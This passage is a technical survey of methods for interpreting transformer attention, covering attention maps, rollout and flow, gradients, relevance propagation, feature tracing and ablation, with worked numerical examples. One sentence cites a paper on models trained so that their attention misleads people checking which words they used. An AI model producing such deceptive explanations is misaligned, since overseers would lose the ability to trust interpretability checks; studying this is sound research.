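A simpler check is to run many prompts that have the same layout but different tokens, then compute the mean and standard deviation of the attention maps. The standard deviation is needed because heads that behave differently can have the same mean. A head that attends only to position 1 in half the prompts and only to position 2 in the other half has a mean of 0.5 on each, and so does a head that always splits its attention evenly between them. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first head and zero for the second.

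Many heads use both position and content. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each attention weight in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as a positional factor times a content factor, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The positional factor favoured nearby tokens in some heads, declined slowly with distance in others, and was roughly even in the rest.

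Varying the reading token separately from the tokens it reads also helps distinguish positional heads from content-based ones. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) studies a task in which a number sets how many places back the model should look. The relevant head reads two places back from a 2 and six places back from a 6. Its target changes with the reading token but not with the tokens at the places it might read, so it counts as positional. A test that changed all the tokens at once would make the head look content-based.

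They trained models with 12 layers and one head per layer on prompts of 17 tokens. In the number task, the model takes up to four such steps back until it reaches a letter. In a matching letter task, each token is a pair, and the second letter of one pair gives the first letter of the next pair to visit. The models learned positional heads for following the numbers and symbolic heads for following the letters. (The number model also used symbolic heads, to keep the answer in place through the later layers.)

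Because of this difference, the letter model handled longer prompts better. When the researchers added irrelevant tokens, it stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to a length of about 850, while the number model could handle almost no extra length. They attribute this to rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. In a simple construction with a single angle θ, a number s at position n gives position j the score cos((n − j − s)θ), which is highest at the correct position, j = n − s. But as the prompt gets longer, some other position must fall close to the same point on the circle and score almost as high. The gap between the two highest scores is at most 2π²/n², which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. Trained models have many angles, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, but their accuracy fell in a similar way.

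### Following a chain

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, used attention maps to work out how a model follows a chain of three links. The input contains pairs such as A B, B C and C D, mixed with pairs from three other chains, and the model has to get from A to D. Muşat trained three models on this task, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, and required them to output the intermediate items, B and C, as well as D. In separate experiments without that requirement, no model learned the task, whatever its depth.

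Muşat plotted every head's attention map on several prompts, guessed what each head was doing, and then replaced its real attention weights with idealised ones that matched the guess. Heads that seemed useful got a weight of one on the expected position and zero elsewhere, while heads that seemed idle had each position attend either evenly or only to itself. A guess counted as good enough if the model still worked after the replacement.

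Only four of the 12 heads mattered in each of the three models. The first always connected the two members of a pair, as in an induction head, but the later ones formed different circuits across the models. None of the models learned the smallest solution, which needs three heads. Idealising all the maps raised the mean squared error from below 0.01 but kept it under 0.05. Also removing one of the remaining reads usually raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89.

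The first useful head was the exception, as making its attention uniform raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat takes this to mean that the head helps later heads without contributing directly to the output. But if the later heads depended on it, disrupting it should have raised the error more. The models may have had another way to connect the members of a pair.

The variety of circuits fits the later finding by Musat and colleagues that random starting weights determine which of several induction circuits a three-layer model learns. Because the circuits vary, a map from one trained model is of little help in deciding where to look in another, even when the task and architecture are the same.

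Muşat found clear patterns in every head's attention map, although eight of the 12 heads did nothing useful. A model can also attend to the right position before the information it needs is there, and the map for that layer would still look as expected. In one example from the number task of Urrutia and colleagues, the last token is a 2, and its attention peaks two places back in the second and third layers. The answer has not yet reached that position, so the model can't copy it until the fourth layer.

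### Staircases in addition

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer, three-head model to add five-digit numbers and write the answer from left to right. Its attention maps suggested much of the algorithm. A complete example, such as 54321+77779=132100, has 18 tokens, so each map is an 18-by-18 grid.

From the "=" onwards, each of the three heads attends to a pair of matching digits, one from each number, and moves one pair to the right in each new row, forming two parallel staircases in its attention map. The heads are one pair apart, so in the row that calculates the thousands digit, one head attends to the thousands pair, another to the hundreds and the third to the tens.

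Quirke and Barez then disabled the heads one row at a time. Only the six rows from the "=" to the second-last token mattered. Disabling the earlier rows had little effect, even though the attention in every row adds up to one. The map also didn't show what each head calculated. When they removed the heads one at a time, they found that one was crucial for adding digits. Without it, the loss on sums with no carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other two raised it only to 0.08, and Quirke and Barez concluded that those two detect carries from the lower digits.

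The staircase explains one of the model's mistakes. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit of the answer is 1 because of a carry that starts in the units. But the heads calculating that digit attend only to the thousands, hundreds and tens. The hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so those columns alone don't determine whether there is a carry. The model often fails on such sums, but it can handle 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only the tens.

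Quirke and Barez chose three heads partly because this made the attention maps easiest to read. With two heads, the model still worked, but a single head attended to several digit pairs at once. With four, two of the staircases overlapped exactly, yet removing either head increased the loss, so heads with identical maps can both be necessary.

The later paper *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) studied 46 models, most with two or three layers, and found that deeper models could learn to handle long carries. An automated search located the same set of steps in all 27 accurate models that could add, though not always in the same heads. In a model that both added and subtracted, the search missed about ten heads that mattered for subtraction, because removing any one of them made little difference while the others remained.

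*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studied how a two-layer model with two heads per layer computes where to carry when adding three-digit numbers. The model has no causal mask and outputs the three digits of its answer at three "=" tokens. Kruthoff averaged the attention maps separately for five kinds of sum, grouped by where carries occurred.

In the first layer, the maps again showed a staircase, as each digit attended to the digit in the same place in the other number. In the second layer, one head attended from each answer position to the digits one place lower. If the tens produced a carry, for example, the hundreds position attended to the tens, where the first layer had already combined the two digits.

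Ablations supported this reading. Over six training runs, removing the most important second-layer head left every digit that needed a carry correct. But in sums with no carries, only 52 percent of hundreds digits and 31 percent of tens digits were correct, and the wrong ones were one too high. Removing the last MLP left most digits that needed no carry correct, but in sums where only the tens produced a carry, just 14 percent of hundreds digits were correct. So the attention head identifies which positions need a carry, and the MLP adds it. Kruthoff notes that in some runs this head was not the only path for the carry.

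Kruthoff also looked for staircases in three language models with seven billion parameters and found them in 164, 190 and 239 heads. In Llemma, one of the three, removing two of these heads cut accuracy on four-digit addition from 87 to 30 percent. Kruthoff tested pairs only from the eight heads that showed the pattern most often, so the results don't show whether most of the other staircases are useful.

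### Telling two names apart

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used one of the smallest tasks in this literature. The model sees two names, then one of them again, and must give the other name at a marker that follows. The correct answer is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John". The task uses six names, which allow only 60 possible sequences.

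A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent. This happened because the marker attended about equally to the first two names, as the attention map showed, and the head raised the score of each name it read.

Such a head gets stuck because no fixed set of weights gives the right answer for every order of names. Suppose it gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the three positions, whatever the names, and raises each name's score in proportion to the weight that name receives. Answering "John Mary Mary" correctly requires w₁ > w₂ + w₃, while answering "John Mary John" correctly requires w₂ > w₁ + w₃. Adding the two gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible. The best the head can do is ignore the third name and divide its attention evenly between the first two.

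The smallest successful model had a second head in the same layer and achieved perfect accuracy. The first head still attended about equally to the first two names and raised both their scores. The second head mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the wrong one's. The sum of the two heads' outputs favoured the correct name, although their roles were not completely separate.

The second head's average map gave about half the weight to the third name and almost a quarter to each of the first two. When Adhikari separated the prompts by which name was repeated, the head seemed to attend to the third name and whichever of the first two was not repeated. A one-layer model can't do this, because each key comes from a single position and the query always comes from the same marker, so the first two names' attention scores can't depend on the third name. If the first name gets more weight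 than the second in "John Mary Mary", it also does in "John Mary John".

Averaging over different names can create the appearance of such a switch. This invented head simply reads Mary wherever she appears:

| Prompt | First name | Second name | Third name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Mary Mary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mary John John | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average, second name repeated** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
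| John Mary John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Average, first name repeated** | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

In both averages, the unrepeated name gets the most attention, although the head has no information about repetition. The third name can still affect the real model through its own attention weight and the content the head copies from it, but the averaged maps don't show how.

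Adhikari also gave every name the same vector, the average of all six, so that the heads' attention to the names could depend only on position. The first head's map hardly changed, which suggests that this head is mainly positional. The second head now attended mostly to the third name's position, so its attention to the first two had depended partly on which names they were.

A two-layer model with one head per layer also learned the task. In this model, the second layer's attention can depend on what the first layer has collected. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by almost 100 percent. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93 percent, and removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by 27 percent.

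### Seeing many prompts, and seeing what heads write

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid of an attention map with a scatterplot. It plots a head's queries and keys from many prompts as points in the same space, arranged so that a query usually lies near the keys it attends to. Clusters and trails in the plot can reveal patterns that hold across all the prompts. Users can view every head at once, then zoom in on a single head or sentence.

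Queries and keys often form two widely separated clusters, which makes them hard to compare. In AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues solve this by shifting all the keys by the same vector. For any given query, this changes every score by the same amount, so the softmax weights stay the same. Reducing the vectors, which have 64 entries in the models they studied, to two or three dimensions is harder because it inevitably distorts some distances. Mahajne and Moldwin's model avoids this problem because its vectors have only two entries. AttentionViz also shows only where heads attend and leaves out what they copy.

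*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) draws one run of GPT-2 as a graph and labels its internal vectors with words, which show some of the content missing from attention maps. Each label is the token that scores highest when the model's final read-out is applied to the vector. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one layer were labeled "Yamato" and "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" in the residual stream rose from under 1 percent before that layer's attention to 25 percent after it.

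The labels can also show when a head lowers the score of the token it reads. GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads raise the score of "Mary", but VISIT shows one in layer 10 that ranks "Mary" last of all tokens and so lowers its score. An attention map could show both kinds of head attending strongly to "Mary".

To keep the graph readable, VISIT draws only the connections with the highest scores, assuming these matter most. A head that combines many weak reads could disappear from the graph. The labels are also approximate, because the final read-out may not be the right way to interpret a vector in the middle of the network. When Katz and Belinkov applied this read-out to head outputs before the output matrix, the resulting words barely overlapped with the model's predictions. After the output matrix, the overlap was clear and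 generally grew with depth.

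## Calculating one trace through several layers

An attention map shows which positions attend to which in one layer, but a token's information may pass through several layers before it reaches the final position. To get one number for each input token, researchers have to combine the maps across layers.

This example uses an invented causal model with two layers, one head per layer and three tokens. In the second layer, only the final position's row matters, because the model's answer is computed from that position.

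| Layer and reading position | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, position 1 | 1 | | |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Some of what the final position copies from position 2 may have come from token 1, because position 2 gave 80 percent of its own attention to token 1 in the first layer. So the answer may not depend mostly on token 2, even though the last row suggests it does.

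Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found this problem in a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should be singular. They scored each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these scores with the attention weights from the position that gives the answer. In the first layer the rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the other five layers it was between −0.11 and 0.29.

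### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the maps. In both, if a layer has several heads, their maps are first averaged into one. Each layer's map is then averaged with the identity matrix, in which every position gives itself a weight of one, to account for the residual stream. In the example, position 2's first-layer row becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0), position 3's becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), and the second-layer row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55).

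Attention rollout multiplies the corrected maps together. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it, and a token's score is the sum of the weights of all its routes.

| Route to the final position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through position 1 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | | |
| Through position 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | |
| Through position 3 | 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 | 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |
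| **Rollout score** | **0.2375** | **0.2675** | **0.495** |

Token 1 gets 0.16 of its total 0.2375, about two thirds, through position 2. The second layer's map doesn't show this contribution and gives position 1 a weight of only 0.1.

Attention flow uses the same corrected weights but treats each one as the capacity of a connection between two positions. A token's score is the largest flow from it to the final position that exceeds no capacity. With two layers, each route from a token passes through a different middle position, so the routes share no connections and each can carry the smaller of its two weights. The scores are 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.50 for token 1, 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 for token 2, and 0.55 for token 3. In deeper models, routes do share connections, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

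Rollout ranks token 2 above token 1, and flow ranks them in the reverse order. The rankings differ because flow scores each token as if the others sent nothing. The connection from position 2 to the final position has a capacity of 0.4, and flow counts all of it toward token 1's score and again toward token 2's. Rollout divides the same 0.4 into 0.16 and 0.24. This is also why rollout scores add up to 1, while the flow scores here add up to 1.5.

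In the verb model, both scores correlated much better with the words' importance than the raw maps did. Calculated through all six layers, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 and flow had 0.70. Flow had already reached 0.70 by the third layer, and Abnar and Zuidema considered it the more reliable of the two. The advantage did not hold in a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. There they compared the scores with gradients, another measure of importance, and neither method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

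### The advantage of early tokens

The verb model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both scores would favour early tokens in a model with a causal mask, and they advised correcting the scores for how many positions each token can reach before using them.

In the invented model, token 1 has three routes to the final position, token 2 has two and token 3 has one. Suppose each position spreads its attention evenly over every position it can read. Rollout then gives (0.319, 0.236, 0.444) for the three tokens, and flow gives (0.50, 0.33, 0.67). Token 1 scores higher than token 2 on both measures. Its flow was also 0.50 with the original weights, so that score is not evidence that the model gives token 1 extra attention.

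Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, proved a general version for networks in which every connection has the same weight. In such a network, flow grows in proportion to the number of positions from the token to the final one. Rollout grows with the number of routes, which for L layers and a token s places back is

N = (s + L − 1)! / ((L − 1)! · s!)

A 28-layer model has 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. The same pattern appeared in pretrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, where flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Replacing tokens, however, showed almost no link between position and importance. Scoring each token by its strongest single route predicted the effects of replacement much better than flow did.

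Depth is only one cause. In a four-layer model trained from scratch, Jin and colleagues calculated a related score that also adds up all routes. When they built it from attention weights, its correlation with a token's nearness to the answer was −0.89, so early tokens tended to score highest. When they built it from how sensitive each vector was to each vector in the layer before, the correlation was only −0.16. The attention weights apparently made many routes that carried little information look usable.

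### Tracing without the residual stream

*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (Wu, Nguyen and Ong, 2020) introduces a method called *Layer-wise Attention Tracing*. The method starts with one unit of attention at the top of the model and works backwards. At each layer, it splits a position's share among the positions that position attended to, in proportion to the attention weights. It leaves out the residual stream and the MLPs.

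If the final position in the invented model starts with a weight of 1, that weight is divided among positions 1, 2 and 3 in the layer below as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Of position 2's 0.8, 0.64 goes to token 1. The totals are 0.75 for token 1, 0.17 for token 2 and 0.08 for token 3, the reverse of rollout's order. With one head, the two calculations differ only in that rollout includes the identity matrix. Which is more accurate depends on how large the heads' outputs are compared with the vectors they are added to, which an attention map doesn't show. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity, which assumes that the two contribute equally.

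The method has another weakness when layers have several heads. It passes attention from each head only to the head with the same number in the layer below, then adds up the heads at the end. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary, and a real head reads a residual stream to which all the earlier heads have written. Suppose that in the second layer head 1 reads position 1 and head 2 reads position 2, while in the first layer position 2 reads token 1 through head 1 and token 2 through head 2. Tokens 1 and 2 then get one unit each. If we swap the numbers of the two first-layer heads, the model computes the same thing, but the method gives both units to token 1 and none to token 2.

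Wu and colleagues used two six-layer models with eight heads per layer, one trained on film reviews and the other on spoken life stories. They drew the traces as a graph, with a dot for every token at every head and layer and darker colours for more accumulated attention. Words with high scores tended to be ones that people had rated as emotional. This makes the scores plausible to a human reader, but it doesn't show that the models' answers depended on those words.

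### What a head copies

Suppose the second layer's value vector at position 2 is set to zero and every attention weight stays the same. The final position still places 80 percent of its attention on position 2 but copies nothing from it. Rollout, flow and Layer-wise Attention Tracing give the same scores as before because they use only the attention weights. Rollout now assigns 0.40 of its total of 1 to copying that doesn't happen. *LIG* (2026) criticises rollout for this and for ignoring the MLPs.

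*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head copies, after the value and output matrices have transformed it. In the example, this lowers position 2's second-layer score from the highest of the three to zero. The measure ignores direction, so copied vectors of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each count as 3 although they cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's later Contribution Weights correct for this.

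Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives much of its attention to the separator token between passages, yet changing that attention hardly affected its predictions. The copied vectors explain this, because the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary words it was −0.06. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by copying shorter vectors from them. Vector length rose steadily as words became rarer, with a correlation of 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency.

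A position with a zero value vector can still influence the answer, as the start token does in "start 7 red =". Suppose that each token's vector in the invented model is the single number 1, and that the heads copy numbers unchanged except at position 2, whose value in the second layer is set to zero. After the first layer, every position holds 2. The second layer's head gives position 2 a weight of 0.8 and the other two positions 0.1 each, so it writes 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 to the final position. If a different token 1 gave position 2 a key that matched less well, the weight on position 2 might fall to 0.5 and the other two weights would rise to 0.25 each. With nothing else changed, the head would then write 1.0. Token 1 would have affected the answer through position 2, even though no content passed from position 2 to the final position.

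*Sightline* gives the general formula. A small change at a source position alters the head's output through the source's value and through its key, and both effects are proportional to the attention weight. The effect through the key is also proportional to the difference between the source's value vector and the head's average value vector, so it usually remains even when the source's value vector is zero.

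### Gradients and relevance

A gradient measures how much the output would change for a small change in each input. It passes through every layer and accounts for the value vectors and MLPs as well as the attention weights.

The three tokens start with the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the attention weights stay fixed. With the original value vectors, the positions hold 2x₁, 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 1.8x₃ after the first layer. The final position then adds 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 times these three sums to what it already holds, which gives 0.95x₁ + 1.07x₂ + 1.98x₃, where the coefficients are the gradients with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃.

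| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | With position 2's value at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last map only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | unchanged |
| Layer-wise Attention Tracing | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | unchanged |
| Rollout | 0.2375 | 0.2675 | 0.495 | unchanged |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | unchanged |
| Gradient, attention fixed | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 0.31, 0.11, 1.98 |

The gradients are exactly four times the rollout scores, so rollout is correct, up to a constant factor, for a model in which heads copy vectors unchanged, attention weights don't depend on the input and there are no MLPs. These conditions fail when the value vector at position 2 is zero. Token 2 then loses nine tenths of its gradient and token 1 loses two thirds, which reverses their ranking.

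Gradients also have a limitation, because they describe only small changes. *Sightline* points out that the gradient of an answer's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so the gradient approaches zero when the model is confident. This effect is extreme in well-trained small models. Nanda and colleagues' addition model, for example, had a loss so close to zero that 1 − p must have been tiny too. The gradients for a and b would both be close to zero, although the answer depends on both. Taking the gradient of the answer's score before the final softmax avoids this factor.

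Relevance propagation divides the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the numbers that produced it. The total must stay the same at every layer, which *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls conservation. Researchers first used the method to find which pixels an image classifier relied on, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of individual heads.

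If all three tokens in the example hold 1, the final position holds 4, of which 1.6 came from position 2. In the first layer, 40 percent of position 2's number came from token 1 and 60 percent from token 2, so 0.64 of the 1.6 traces back to token 1 and 0.96 to token 2. Adding up all the routes from each token gives 0.95, 1.07 and 1.98 again. In a linear model with fixed attention, relevance is the gradient times the input.

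In a real transformer, an attention weight multiplies a value vector, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. CP-LRP treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value. AttnLRP splits the relevance between the weight and the value, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

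The choice matters for the induction head, where the first A affects the answer through the key at B's position. A method that treats attention weights as constants gives that key no credit at all. AttnLRP can give it some. Its rule for the softmax is

R(score i) = score i × (R(weight i) − weight i × Σ_j R(weight j))

where R is the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this from the ordinary derivative of the softmax and shows that the whole method amounts to gradient times input with altered rules for products, normalisation and activation functions. The first factor has an awkward consequence. Shifting every key by the same vector, as AttentionViz does, leaves the attention weights as they were but changes the relevance of each score. Two models that behave identically can therefore get different traces.

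### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued over a more basic version of this problem in 2019. The main papers studied text classifiers with attention near the output, usually on top of a recurrent network. Recurrent networks process a text word by word and carry information forward in a running state.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither condition held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. They also often found very different weights that barely changed the prediction. One model attended mainly to "waste" in a negative review, but moving the attention to "was"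 did not change its prediction.

Agreement was much higher, about 0.65 on both datasets, when the network encoded each word separately before attention. A recurrent network mixes the words first, so the vector it attends to at the position of "waste" also contains information about the neighbouring words.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Deleting the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. This may be partly because several sentences supported the same answer. When Serrano and Smith deleted weights one after another until the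 decision changed, ordering them by gradient often took fewer deletions than starting with the highest weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained so that their attention could mislead someone checking which words the models used.

The best-known reply is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). It accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number will have many sets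 of attention weights that give the same result.

They then ran their own tests. On two news datasets, forcing the weights to be equal hardly reduced performance, so they could not use those tasks to answer the question. On the others, they trained a simpler network that processed each word separately and combined the words using weights from the original model. This network did better with those weights than with weights it learned itself. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, for example, it scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.699 with its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. With weights from a model they had trained to attend differently, it did much worse on three of the four tasks and just as well on the fourth.

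Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted weights that no very different set could replace without changing the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that too strict. Either way, a high weight alone does not show that a source matters. More recent work on pretrained transformers is consistent with this. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to punctuation and words such as "of" by 16 to 24 percent and found no improvement in how well GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model used context.

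### One layer and many layers

Jain and Wallace found better agreement without mixing, which suggests that attention weights should be most informative in a transformer's first layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, January 2026) compared shallow and deep transformers on data where the right answer was known.

In one study, researchers simulated sets of variables that change over time and chose which past values would affect each variable. They then trained transformers to forecast the next values and tried to recover those dependencies from the trained models. In one-layer transformers, the dependencies they read from the attention weights were fairly accurate and agreed well with those from relevance propagation. In deep transformers, the attention weights revealed little about the dependencies.

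The deep models had still learned the dependencies. Wang and colleagues used relevance propagation to recover them, and it was more accurate on deep models than on shallow ones when the relationships were nonlinear or spanned long delays. They attribute the failure of the attention weights to the repeated mixing of positions, together with the residual stream and the MLPs.

The experiment compared raw attention with relevance, so it doesn't show how much of the gap rollout would close. It also tested the traces against the process that generated the data, so if a model forecast well by using a variable merely correlated with the true cause, an accurate trace of that model would count as a mistake. Wang and colleagues proved that the variables a model uses match the true causes under certain conditions, including that no hidden variable creates false links and that no effect occurs in the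 same time step as its cause. When they added hidden variables to the simulation, accuracy fell.

### Tracing features instead of heads

Most of these methods assume that a head's attention map describes one kind of read. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports evidence that a large model can spread one function over several heads while each head takes part in several functions. They call this attention superposition.

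To test it, they trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each moving one kind of information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention maps. When they allowed each feature only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. The single-head features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. If this is right, one head's map blends reads made for different purposes, and averaging the heads, as rollout does, blends them further.

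*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic paper, traces features through the heads instead. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, finds these directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of features plus an error.

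With both vectors written as sums of features, an attention score splits into one term for each pair of features. An invented score of 6 might consist of 5 from one pair, 3 from a second and −2 from a third. Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms to explain why the head attended where it did. They also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature and a target feature:

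contribution of head h = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV,h v_s) · A_h(t,s)

The two a's are the features' strengths, the two v's are their directions, and A_h(t,s) is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A head contributes strongly only if it attends to the source and copies the source feature in a form that matches the target. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer.

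They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier version of their graph showed only that the answer came from the first "Sally", while the new version also showed why the model attended there. Some heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle became active. Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An induction head works in the same two steps, but it matches exact tokens rather than these broader categories.

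To check this, they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the 3 to 10 percent of heads that contributed most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, suppressing the feature in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, so other heads had probably been compensating.

The method explains each score but not the competition between positions in the softmax. A position may get most of the attention because the others scored badly, and finding that out still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position in the "Aunt Sally" example, so if the text had named two aunts, their trace would not explain how the model chose the more recent one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*,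 also split attention scores into interpretable parts, and tried their method first in a simplified setting.

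## Testing a route by cutting it or swapping what it carries

Most traces describe an ordinary run of a model. To test whether the answer depends on a traced route, researchers cut the route or replace the values it carries, let the later layers recompute, and compare the new output with the old one.

### Removing a head

The bluntest way to cut a route is to ablate a whole head by replacing its output. The weights and the earlier layers stay the same, and the later layers compute with the replacement. If the answer gets worse, the model was probably using something in that head's output, but the effect also depends on the replacement.

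In a made-up model, a head writes 10, 11 or 12 into one entry of the residual stream, depending on the token it reads. The next layer subtracts 11 and uses the difference. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0, so that layer gets −11, far from the −1, 0 or 1 it had in training. The answer may then go wrong even if it doesn't depend on which token the head read. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 11. Resampling replaces it with the head's output from another, randomly chosen prompt, so the next layer always receives 10, 11 or 12, as in training.

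Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, so they used mean ablation instead. They studied sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model has to give the name that appears only once. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name was repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

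The average of a head's outputs can also be a vector that the head never writes. If a head writes (1, 0) for one token and (0, 1) for another, its mean is (0.5, 0.5). Resampling avoids this, but a random replacement sometimes equals the original. With three equally likely values, that happens a third of the time, so researchers have to average over many replacements.

### Cutting one read

Ablating a head removes everything it reads at every position. To cut only one read, researchers mask the attention from one source to one destination. They can do this before the softmax by setting the score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does, or to a huge negative number. The source's weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. If the source had weight a, every other weight is divided by 1 − a, as *WISH* (2026) derives. They can also set the source's weight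 to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged, which has the same effect as zeroing the source's value vector for that read.

Suppose the head gives the source attention weight a and copies the vector v from it, and m is the weighted average of what the head copies from the other positions. The head then writes av + (1 − a)m. Cutting the route after the softmax removes av. Cutting it before the softmax leaves m, which changes the output by a(m − v). If v is zero, as for the start token in the earlier example "start 7 red =", only cutting before the softmax can change the output, so an effect from that cut doesn't by itself show that the source's content matters.

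Running both cuts helps separate the two effects. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) does this for the start token in a model that chooses robot actions. Masking before the softmax changed the attention layer's immediate output more, on average, than zeroing the value did. But it changed the final action less from all 15 starting states, so the size of the immediate change was a poor guide to the effect on the final action. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) recommends cutting other reads in the same layers for comparison. If those cuts do just as much damage, the effect isn't specific to the route.

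Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, masked reads in all heads at once, across a window of neighbouring layers. One of their models was a 48-layer GPT-2, which they gave prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Stopping the final position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") cut the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered that probability in earlier layers. These results show at which layers information moves directly to the final position, though it may have been present at the source much earlier.

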